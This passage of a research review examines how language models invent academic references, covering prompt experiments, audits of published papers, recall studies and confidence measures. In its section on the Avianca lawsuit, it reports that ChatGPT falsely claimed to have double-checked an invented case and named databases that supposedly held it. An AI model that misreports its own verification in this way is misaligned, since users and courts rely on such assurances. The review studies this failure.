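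The rest include real references as well as invented ones. The software labeled between 36% and 61% of references "unresolved" because they resembled a real record without clearly matching it. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and judged 16 invented and 4 real, but could not tell whether the other 15 were real.

The year window worsened the results more than any other single constraint. Part of this is surely a recall problem, because models have seen fewer mentions of recent papers and may have stored nothing about many of them. Naser's results fit this explanation, since all ten models did worse on "recent" papers than on "seminal" ones.

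We can learn more about control from the number of references. GPT-4o gave an average of 4.97 references per question at baseline and 5.00 with the year window, although the share that the software could confirm fell from about one in four to one in fifty. Only 0.1% of its references had dates outside the window. The model met the requirements for count and dates, which it could do by writing suitable text, but did not adjust its output to whether the works existed. If it had any signal that its references had become much worse, that signal did not change how many it gave.

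But the prompt required exactly five. A person who had to name five papers and could think of only one might also start guessing, and that wouldn't show that they couldn't tell a guess from a memory. Most of these tests require a fixed number, so they measure mainly what a model can recall and how strongly it complies with a quota, and they are poor tests of monitoring. A better test would allow up to five references, reward real ones and penalize invented ones, and check whether the model gives fewer as the topics get harder.

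Claude Sonnet's results with the survey instructions suggest that some of its baseline failures were failures of recall. It gave about 1.9 confirmed references per question at baseline (38.1% of 5) and about 3.8 with the survey instructions (47.5% of 8). So for a typical question, its weights seem to have held usable references that the shorter request did not bring out, even though about three of its five baseline references could not be confirmed. This evidence is weak, because a survey is a broader request that more works can satisfy, and the software checked only whether a work exists, not whether it supports the claim. The two smaller models got worse with the same instructions.

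Naser ran 3,030 control prompts that told models not to cite specific papers, authors or references, and found no formal citations in any answer. This shows that models can withhold all citations when a user tells them to. Because the prompts ruled out citations, the result doesn't support Naser's conclusion that prompts induce invented citations and that models have no intrinsic tendency to produce them. To avoid inventing citations, a model needs the finer control to withhold doubtful references while still giving sound ones.

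In the main instructions, Naser asked models to cite only papers they were confident exist and to list at least eight. A model with only six good references can't do both. Most of the models either put the quota first or were wrongly confident. The GPT-5 models gave shorter lists and had lower rates of invented citations, which would fit their putting the confidence instruction first. Naser suggests roughly the same explanation, but the supplied-list problem makes it uncertain.

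In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under looser and stricter citation requirements. Documents written under stricter requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written with no requirements more often made conceptual claims without support. Dropping the requirement to cite sources may therefore move some errors from the reference list into the prose, where they are harder to catch. Thirty-six documents across four systems is a small sample, so the result is tentative.

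### Invented references in published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit of published work, estimates how many citations are invented without trying to identify individual ones. It covers 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers searched for each title in large databases and then in Google Scholar, and tracked the share they could not find. Some titles always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers used the share from before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the increase above it.

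The share of unmatched references was fairly flat until late 2022 and rose most steeply from the middle of 2024. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. Extending the trend to December gives an estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025. Within arXiv, subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also tend to have more unmatched references (r = 0.44).

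The increase in unmatched references came mostly from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched. Papers with half or more unmatched remained rare. We would expect this pattern if authors add a few references suggested by a model to a list that is otherwise their own.

The invented references also tend to name prominent people. Where the author names matched real researchers, those researchers had published 69% more papers than those named in comparable real references. This fits both Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 recalls famous records best and the idea that invented citations reuse the names most common in training data.

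An audit in *The Lancet* found a far smaller total of 4,046 invented references, in 2,810 of about 2.5 million papers, or about one paper in 890. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, about twice the *Lancet* total.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each number measures. The *Lancet* figure counts references in identified papers, and such a count has to leave out doubtful cases. There can be many of these. In a separate audit of conference papers, Xu and colleagues used software that flagged 2,530 references as possibly invalid, and sixteen assistants spent about a month checking them. More than half were real, another fifth were websites and other non-academic sources, and only 603 were untraceable. An estimate of excess doesn't leave out doubtful cases, so it can include inventions that nobody could prove one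 at a time, but it also includes anything else that made references harder to match after 2022. For instance, recent papers cite recent works, which databases may not have indexed yet. The search in Google Scholar should remove some of those cases.

The estimate of 146,932 is also extrapolated from the trend through August and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central. The sample contains fewer than 300,000 references a month on average, and 0.27% of that is about 800, so the figure of 8,140 must have been scaled up about tenfold. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the estimated total for August. Zhao, Wang and colleagues still consider their total a lower bound because they check only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented details passes.

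The rise came later in conference papers. Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at eight machine learning and computer security conferences. The share with at least one invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% through 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had 391 invalid references in 308 papers over the six years, and 332 of those references were untraceable. Niimi reports that Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 accepted papers with at least one invented reference at three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025.

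Some untraceable references predate 2023, so language models can't be blamed for all of them. A 2022 security paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper, but the conference's full proceedings contain no such paper. People also copy citation errors. Sixteen papers cite AugMix, a well-known article on image recognition, by the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced the error to the citation button on a website that hosts conference papers.

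### Why published counts can't identify the failure

Several people fail to catch an invented reference before it appears in a published paper. Of 94 researchers who answered a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% admitted to pasting in references without checking them, and 23 of 30 reviewers said they don't check reference lists thoroughly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that arXiv's moderators miss 79% of the invented references submitted to it. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85% of the apparently invented references remained.

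The published rate therefore depends on the behavior of both models and authors. It is roughly u · h · (1 − c), where u is the share of references that authors take from a model, h is the share of those that are invented, and c is the share of invented references that authors or editors remove. If h is 40%, we can't tell from published papers alone whether a published rate of 0.4% means that authors take 1% of their references from models and check none of them, or that they take 10% and remove 90% of the invented ones.

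Counts of invented references in published work don't record which model the author used, what the author asked for, or whether the model gave a warning. If a chatbot wrote "please verify these references" and the author deleted the sentence, the published reference looks the same as one that came with no warning. These counts are therefore nearly useless for estimating how often models fail to monitor themselves.

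We don't know whether these references came from models working without search. Chatbots became popular in early 2023, but the steepest rise in invented references began about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and of research assistants that collect citations from the web. Xu and colleagues connect the jump in 2025 to software agents that write whole sections with little supervision. Neither group tested its explanation. If they are right, many of the invented references now in print came from systems that could search for the cited work.

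## Experiments that separate missing knowledge from failed recall

Two research groups have run experiments to tell failed encoding from failed recall. Both asked about the same fact in several ways, reasoning that a right answer to any version shows that the weights hold something about it. They used short questions with one right answer, about things that Wikipedia or quiz writers had covered. Such questions are easy to grade, but none were about citations, and it is unclear how far the results apply to obscure papers.

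### Ten questions about one fact

Calderon and colleagues, at Google Research and the Technion in Israel, built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia. One of them is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. Each fact comes with ten tasks:

- Two tasks test encoding. In one, the model has to complete the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before Paterson's name. In the other, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished sentence.
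- Four tasks test recall, with no passage to help. Two "direct" questions ask for the bassist, once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday wording. Two "reverse" questions ask which band Paterson formed with the other three.
- Four tasks repeat the recall questions as multiple choice.

Each model answered every question eight times, and it passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. Calderon and colleagues call a fact encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and known if it passes all four recall questions. The models answered the recall questions both with and without thinking (writing intermediate text before the answer). They did the encoding tasks only without thinking, so that they couldn't reason their way to a fact they had never stored.

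The results put each fact into one of five profiles. An encoding failure is a fact that the model neither encodes nor knows, and a recall failure is one that it encodes but doesn't know even with thinking. A fact that the model both encodes and knows counts as direct recall if it knows the fact without thinking, and as recall with thinking if it has to think first. The fifth profile, inference without encoding, covers facts that the model fails to complete in context but knows once it thinks, perhaps by working them out from other facts. This profile accounts for no more than 3.2% of facts for any of the 13 models.

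The table gives the other four profiles for seven of the models, as percentages of facts.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
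| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

GPT-5 encodes 95% of the facts but fails to recall 34% without thinking and 12% with it. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% but fails to recall 26% without thinking and 11% with it. By these definitions, recall failures account for about three-quarters of the facts that GPT-5 fails to produce and almost nine-tenths of those that Gemini 3 Pro fails to produce.

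In Calderon and colleagues' results for the Gemma models, which differ mainly in size, larger models appear to store more facts and also recall a larger share of the facts they store. The share of encoded facts that the model recalls directly rises from 6% (0.9 of 14.3) in the 1B model to 37% in the 12B model and 47% in the 27B model. Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that a larger model stores more without necessarily getting better at recalling it. Recall failures do rise from 13% of all facts in the smallest model to 32% in the largest, but only an encoded fact can be a recall failure, and the largest model encodes five times as many facts as the smallest.

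### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. This suggests that the leading models have the capacity to store most rare facts, although researchers have usually attributed errors on such facts to a lack of capacity.

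GPT-5 also had more trouble with reversed questions, answering both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2024) described this weakness, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to answer when asked what B is. Calderon and colleagues think this is a recall problem, rather than a sign that the model stores the link in only one direction, as many had concluded. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier.

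A model could pass the multiple-choice question even if it stores the link in only one direction. If Love and Money is among the options, the model can start from that name and go forward to the bassist, the direction it learned. Whether the link runs one way or both, the weights hold the fact and the open question fails to bring it out. A request for papers on a topic may be hard for the same reason, since reference lists usually print the authors before the title, which names the topic.

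A model that can recognize the right answer to a multiple-choice question may still be unable to catch its own invented references. The question displays the right answer alongside the wrong ones, but a model that has just invented a reference has only the wrong answer and nothing better to compare it with.

### One success for "encoded", four for "known"

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tries, but as known only if it passes all four of four tries. Suppose a model passes any question about any fact 93% of the time, independently, and the Wikipedia passage doesn't help it. It would encode 1 − 0.07² = 99.5% of the facts and know 0.93⁴ = 75% of them. About 25% of facts would then be encoded but not known, close to Gemini 3 Pro's result, even though this model is no worse at recall than at completing passages.

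The same arithmetic can produce the popularity result. If the pass rate is 96% for popular facts and 89% for rare ones, with or without the passage, then 85% of popular facts and 63% of rare ones count as known, while 99.8% and 98.8%, respectively, count as encoded. The gap is 22 points for recall and one point for encoding, and both gaps arise only because rare facts are somewhat harder.

Real questions about one fact aren't independent, and two wordings of the same question probably pass or fail together, which weakens this effect. GPT-5's results in the two directions, however, are close to independent. It passes the direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and the reverse questions for 74%. It would know 61% of encoded facts if the failures were unrelated, and 74% if every fact that failed in the direct form also failed in reverse. It actually knew about 65%. On direct questions alone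 it fails 17% of encoded facts, so roughly half of its direct recall failures come from adding the reverse questions. Even the 17% includes facts that it recalled in one wording but not the other.

Calderon and colleagues checked other pass marks, up to 99% of answers right, and found encoding still nearly saturated and recall failures more prominent. We would expect this from the definitions, because a higher pass mark lowers the pass rate more for recall, which requires four successes, than for encoding, which requires only one. Their data allow a fairer comparison. The second encoding task is the direct question preceded by the passage, so the pass rates for that question with and without the passage would show how much the passage helps.

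The study also can't show how recall compares with self-monitoring. Each question's grade is the share of right answers among those graded right or wrong, so "I don't know" doesn't count. A model that abstains seven times out of eight gets a perfect grade if its one answer is right, and if that answer is wrong it gets zero, the same as a model that is wrong all eight times. Calderon and colleagues report that under 5% of answers couldn't be graded as right or wrong, but their prompts asked for only the answer. They call recall the bottleneck in comparison with encoding, and their scores don't measure how many of the wrong answers a model could have flagged.

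The study compares a recall failure to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. But a person in that state knows the word is missing, while the models tested mostly gave a wrong answer.

### What thinking adds

The effect of thinking is better evidence for failed recall than the encoding test is. The model faces the same four questions under the same rule with and without thinking, using the same weights and no outside information. If GPT-5 fails a fact without thinking and passes it with thinking, it must already have had the fact or the means to infer it. Among models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled. It also helped most where recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap from nine points to two.

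Calderon and colleagues considered whether thinking merely makes answers more varied, so that at least one of eight is more likely to be right by chance. That doesn't explain the results for most of the models trained to think, because they also got nearly all eight answers right on more questions. It does fit the results for the Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step. They got at least one answer right more often, but nearly all eight right less often.

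Another of their arguments is weaker. Thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, compared with 40–65% for encoded facts, and they take this difference as a sign that thinking finds stored facts. But an encoded fact may have missed the "known" threshold by only one question out of four, so a small improvement would be enough to recover it, while a fact that failed even with its passage was probably much further from the threshold. The recovered share also doesn't subtract the facts that a model knew without thinking but not with it, which still count as direct recall.

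In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning helps models answer factual questions even when the questions don't require it. They used three models that can answer with reasoning on or off, and sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions, half from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA and half built from simple templates. Reasoning raised the chance that at least one answer was right, and nearly doubled that chance for one model on one question set. It helped no more on questions that required several steps than on simple ones.

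Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the template questions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain doesn't come only from switching to reasoning mode. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it answers. On SimpleQA, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler, and filler never did as well as real reasoning.

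The rest comes from what the model writes. Its reasoning on these questions rarely contained deduction and often listed related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted those facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the same model the list with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain in reachable answers. They compare the effect to priming in human memory, where thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve.

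The model writes those reminders itself, and some of them are false. The researchers checked every stated fact with a version of Gemini that could search the web, and found that reasoning with invented facts led to wrong answers substantially more often. Question difficulty could explain some of this, since a model is likely to get both the reminders and the answer wrong on a hard question. But favoring attempts whose stated facts were all true also raised accuracy, so difficulty can't explain all of it. When asked for a citation, a model may find a real paper by first listing real authors in the field, but if it invents those authors, it is more likely to build its citation on them.

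Monitoring matters in two ways. First, a model that gives the right answer 5% of the time has a 99% chance of producing it at least once in 100 tries, but a user sees only one answer, so something has to select the correct one. Second, thinking takes extra compute, and in the leading models 10–20% of the WikiProfile facts were accessible only with thinking. Using it only when needed requires detecting when the direct answer isn't good enough.

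How much a model can recall also depends on its training. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and search-engine questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. Without it, the models didn't reason as well as they could when recalling facts, although they need no such instruction for mathematics or code. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers improved their recall. The 11–12% of facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro missed even with thinking may therefore include some that a better-trained model of the same size could recall.

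### Asking the same question thirty ways

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use a second design, which they call a re-elicitation test. They repeat a question that a model has answered wrongly, varying the wording, the instructions and how randomly the model picks its tokens. If any version gets the right answer, they count the knowledge as accessible.

They had practical reasons for the test. Of the 91 conference papers on hallucination they reviewed, 15% passed their filters on definitions and concluded that models need outside knowledge. Most of those papers had never checked whether rewording the question would be enough.

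The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and SimpleQA, and the models were Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each question had 30 paraphrases, three instructions that asked only for an answer, and five randomness settings. A second run added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Each wrongly answered question then got one of three labels:

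- A semantic illusion is an error for which at least one version of the question got the right answer. The name comes from studies in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark say "two", although they know it was Noah.
- Expressed uncertainty means that no version got the right answer and the model hedged or abstained on at least one.
- A confabulation means that every version got a wrong answer, without a hedge. (This differs from the clinical meaning of the word, false statements made without intent to deceive.)

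Using about ten paraphrases, the labels divided the errors as follows.

| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only instructions | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With an invitation to say "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

By this test, small models also have some access to most of the facts they get wrong. Labels based on ten paraphrases agreed well with labels based on all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kim and colleagues also checked whether the paraphrases leaked hints, and found that on average they did not make the right answer more probable than the original wording did.

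### One lucky answer and one hedge

That check rules out hints but not lucky guesses. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right on each of ten independent tries has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of being right at least once, and its error would then be classified as a semantic illusion. The full grid of answer-only conditions has 30 × 3 × 5 = 450 versions of each question. These aren't independent tries, but they still give even a very poor guesser many chances. Kim and colleagues call the confabulation rate an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, because more paraphrases can only lower it. That holds if one right answer is enough to prove access. If some right answers are lucky guesses, the true share of inaccessible facts could be higher than 36%.

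Most of the semantic illusions were close to this borderline. In the median case, Gemma was right on 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%, or about five and four out of 30. A typical semantic illusion would fail the WikiProfile rule, which requires more than half of the answers to be right. It would help to know how the wrong answers were distributed. If a model gives the right answer five times and 25 different wrong ones once each, it has clearly stored something, and choosing the most common answer would find it. If it gives the right answer five times and the same wrong name 25 times, the case is harder, because asking again would mostly produce the same error.

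The weak hits also explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Calderon and colleagues found no effect of wording in 104 statistical tests, while Kim and colleagues corrected more than half of all errors by changing wording, instructions and settings. The 104 tests checked whether one style of wording does better overall. Individual answers can change with the wording even when neither style does better overall.

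Both studies tested Gemma 3 12B. In WikiProfile, it had encoded 53% of the facts it couldn't recall directly, fairly close to the 62% the other study reports for Gemma and Llama together. Both figures come from lenient tests of what a model has encoded, so their agreement is only partly reassuring.

The label for expressed uncertainty is as lenient as the one for semantic illusions, because a single hedge under any condition is enough, even if the model gave confident wrong answers to the original question and every other version. Confabulations fell from 36% to 4% because an explicit invitation to hedge got the models to do so at least once on about nine-tenths of the questions they never got right and never hedged on without it. If the models hedge selectively, that suggests a failure of control. It doesn't mean that they would normally have warned anyone, since one hedge in any condition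 counts.

The labels can't show whether a model has a usable signal for when to abstain. An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model gave even one right answer, no matter how often it also said "I don't know", and questions it answered correctly at first are excluded. A model that said "I don't know" to every question whenever the instruction allowed it would produce nearly the same shift from 36% to 4%. To distinguish such a model from one with a usable signal, we need to know how often the instruction made it abstain on questions it otherwise got right.

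### Which detectors and repairs work for which errors

Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or repairing hallucinations. The methods saw only the original question, without the paraphrases or the labels. Seven of the methods use some estimate of the model's uncertainty, and their average results were:

| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
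| Errors missed, answer-only labels | 36% | 34% | 23% |
| Errors missed, labels with the invitation | 36% | 50% | 31% |
| Detected errors corrected, answer-only labels | 30% | 4% | 0% |
| Detected errors corrected, labels with the invitation | 30% | 2% | 0.4% |

Detectors that measure uncertainty from the model's words were best at catching expressed uncertainty and worst at catching confabulations. Those that measure it from internal activations did best on confabulations. Methods that compare several of the model's answers were the best of the seven at repairing semantic illusions, which makes sense because inconsistent answers define that label. Repairing a confabulation usually required outside knowledge. Methods that supply it corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected, while the other methods corrected almost none.

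The methods that supply outside knowledge also corrected more semantic illusions than confabulations, although correcting a semantic illusion shouldn't require outside knowledge. Kim and colleagues suggest the added text often lacked the missing fact. The text may also have worked as a reminder, like the lists of related facts that Gekhman and colleagues gave to Gemini.

The 30% repair rate for semantic illusions is less impressive because the models were already right on 13–17% of the paraphrases in the median case, so simply asking again would have fixed a good part of these errors. The 50% miss rate for confabulations is uncertain because it averages over seven methods whose results varied widely (the standard deviation was 34 points) and concerns only 4% of the errors.

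Kim and colleagues also criticize the detectors for flagging expressed uncertainty more readily than the other two kinds of error, because a hedged answer isn't a hallucination. But under the answer-only instructions, almost none of these errors came with a hedge. Most of the questions that the invitation moved into this category had first received a confident wrong answer, which a detector was correct to flag. The result could even count in the detectors' favor, because they did best on errors where the model would express doubt if asked.

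### From Wikipedia facts to obscure references

These facts may be better documented than the details of a little-known article. Calderon and colleagues note that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. They chose it partly because developers are likely to favor it in training data, which would give even small models a chance of encoding some of the facts. Their filters also favored well-documented facts. They had a language model with Google Search answer each question, and they dropped a fact if any of its questions turned out to be ambiguous or to have several answers. Fewer than half of the initial 5,000 facts remained.

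A "rare" fact in WikiProfile comes from a page that few people visit, but it is still in Wikipedia, which other websites copy. The page numbers of an article cited three times may appear in only a handful of documents, so the encoding rate for such details could be far below 95%. That could be one reason GPT-4.1's citations of real works in Niimi's test were worse for works with fewer citations.

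A reference also combines many facts. If a model had a 95% chance of having encoded each of nine fields, and these chances were independent, it would hold the complete record for 63% of works. Errors in references tend to cluster, so the real figure would probably be higher, though still below the rate for a single field.

The balance between recall and encoding failures also depends on model size. Recall failures outnumber encoding failures in the leading models, but Gemma 3 12B has slightly more encoding failures, and nearly all of the 1B model's failures are encoding failures. Several audits of invented citations used small models, so the high rates of invention they found may reflect missing knowledge much more than GPT-5's results on Wikipedia would suggest.

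Neither design applies directly to an invented citation, because there is no true record for the model to complete. Researchers could instead collect real papers on topics for which a model invents references. They could then give the model a passage that cites one of these papers, followed by a reference list cut off partway through that paper's entry, and see whether it completes the entry. If it often can, the model had stored real references that it failed to produce. If it almost never can, neither more reasoning nor a reworded prompt will produce a real reference, and the model can avoid inventing one only by searching or by saying that it has none.

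## Asking models about their own citations and confidence

Early in 2023, New York lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for court decisions that would help his client, Roberto Mata. Mata was suing the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyers cited the decisions ChatGPT supplied in a filing on March 1, but ChatGPT had invented six of them. Judge Castel (2023) imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Willison (2025) calls this the first widely publicized incident of its kind in *AI Hallucination Cases*.

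One of the six was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Like the marketing article that GPT-4.1 invented for Niimi, it combined real details. Two of its three named judges sit on that court, and the third sits on a different appeals court. Its docket number belongs to one real case and its page reference to another.

When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it answered yes, according to the exchange printed in Hackaday's *ChatGPT v the legal system* (2023). When he asked for its source, it apologized for the confusion, claimed to have found the case "upon double-checking", and named two legal databases that supposedly held it. It also said the other cases were real. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, objects that ChatGPT had no way to double-check.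 He suspects that its training data contained many conversations in which people answered "are you sure?" with "yes, I double-checked".

It isn't clear when Schwartz asked. His first affidavit implied that these assurances had misled him, but he later claimed he asked only after Judge Castel demanded an explanation, when he already suspected the answer. Castel held the changing accounts against him.

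The exchange is weak evidence about self-monitoring, because it is one set of answers from one conversation. Schwartz also asked about "the other cases you provided", which suggests that ChatGPT had presented the cases as real earlier in the conversation. That would have made a "yes" more likely. A single reply also can't show how much the answers vary. When Willison asked for a summary of *Varghese* in May 2023, ChatGPT sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes replied that it couldn't find any information about the case.

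### Whether a work exists, and who wrote it

A fairer way to test a model is to ask it in a fresh session and repeat the question. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had six models each write five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They searched the web for each exact title and counted it as invented if the search found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each person's labels matched the search results for at least 99.

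GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and GPT-3 73.6%. The three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 invented between 66% and 77%.

The researchers then questioned each model about the titles it had generated. For the direct queries, they asked whether the work exists, using three wordings, two of which mentioned that a language model or an assistant had written the title. They recorded the share of "yes" among ten answers to each wording. For the indirect queries, they asked who wrote the work in three separate sessions, then had the same model rate the overlap between each pair of author lists from 0 to 100%. The average overlap is the title's score. The idea comes from detectives, who question witnesses separately and ask for details instead of a yes or no.

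One title in the paper is "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model answered "yes" to the direct query, but its answers to the indirect query included these three lists:

- Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov, Omri Weinstein
- Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra, Amit Sahai
- Anup Rao, Amir Yehudayoff

No name appears twice, so these lists would score 0. The title looks like an invented extension of a real book, Rao and Yehudayoff's *Communication Complexity and Applications*. For a real textbook, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, GPT-4 named the same authors in all three sessions and scored 1. If two lists match and the other shares no names with them, the score is 1/3.

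Both kinds of query worked well for GPT-4, with an AUROC of 0.887 for the plainest direct query and 0.878 for the indirect one. Indirect queries did better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama. Combining the two kinds gave the best results for every model, but nothing worked well for the smaller Llamas. So a direct question about existence, the kind that failed Schwartz, can be informative when someone asks it ten times outside the original conversation and counts the answers.

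Agrawal and colleagues list the indirect scores of 30 real and 30 invented titles from GPT-4. Keeping only titles that score 0.67 or more would retain 21 of the real ones and 2 of the invented ones. As a rough estimate, if the same proportions held for all 1,000 titles, this filter would cut the share of invented titles from 47% to about 8% but discard 30% of the real ones.

Some real works score badly because the model recalls the title but not the authors. ChatGPT scored 0 on 8 of its 30 real titles, and GPT-4 on 2. The test can't distinguish a partly remembered work from an invented one.

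The opposite error occurs when an invented title suggests obvious authors. GPT-4 invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. It also scored 1 on "Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach", which the search counted as invented. A real book has the same title except that it ends in "Method" instead of "Approach", so GPT-4 may well have named the right authors for a real book whose title it got wrong.

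### Who does the monitoring in a consistency check

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can in a sense "know" when it is inventing a reference, and that the fault may therefore lie more in how it generates text than in its training. That conclusion seems too strong for the indirect test, in which the researchers do most of the monitoring. In each session, the model usually just names some authors and cannot see its answers from the other sessions. The researchers decide to ask again, compare the answers and choose a cutoff. The same model does rate how much the answers overlap, but they used it for this only because it matched names better than the simpler software they tried.

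Still, if three sessions give three different first authors, the model's probabilities for that name were probably spread over many people in each session. A single run would already contain much of the information the experimenter gets by repeating it. Ordinary generation picks one name and continues, without using the spread as a reason to stop. The result therefore supports the view that models have some information they could use to monitor themselves, but it doesn't show that they use it that way.

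A direct query is closer to self-monitoring because the model itself makes the assessment. But in a fresh session, the title is just text in the prompt. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that the models in their similar setup had no way to tell words they had written from words someone else supplied. The model may be judging which titles sound real, as it could for anyone's reference list. Agrawal and colleagues tested each model only on its own titles. Having models judge each other's titles as well would show whether any is especially good at spotting its own inventions.

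### Other ways to measure confidence

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found their probabilities poorly calibrated. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that models of up to 52 billion parameters were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt showed the options with letters.

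To extend this to open questions, they introduced a measure called P(True). The model first proposes an answer. The researchers then show it the question and that answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability it assigns to "True". Larger models did better. Calibration was good when the prompt included worked examples and worse without them. The task is hard partly because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible.

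Performance improved when the prompt also showed several other answers the model had given to the same question. The researchers still collect the answers, as in other consistency checks, but the model evaluates them. A chatbot could do something similar by drafting several references and comparing them before it replies.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before any answer was proposed, the probability that they would answer a question correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". The training target for each question was the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct. The predictions generalized partly from trivia to mathematics and code, but were poorly calibrated there. The predicted probability also rose when the prompt included a relevant document.

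A model could predict P(IK) by learning which questions are hard for everyone, which wouldn't be self-monitoring. To test this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each predicted its own successes better than the other's. This is direct evidence of some self-knowledge, but the effect was small and appeared only after the models were trained for the task.

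A third approach is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. The entropy for a question x is then

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) · ln P(c | x)

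where the sum runs over the clusters c, and P(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in cluster c. If the probabilities aren't available, the share of sampled answers in each cluster can stand in for them.

One of their examples asks what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. A model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. If six of ten answers were G12C and four were G12D, the entropy would be −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10 = 2.30. The three author lists for the communication complexity survey would give ln 3 = 1.10, so an indirect query is much like a small semantic entropy test.

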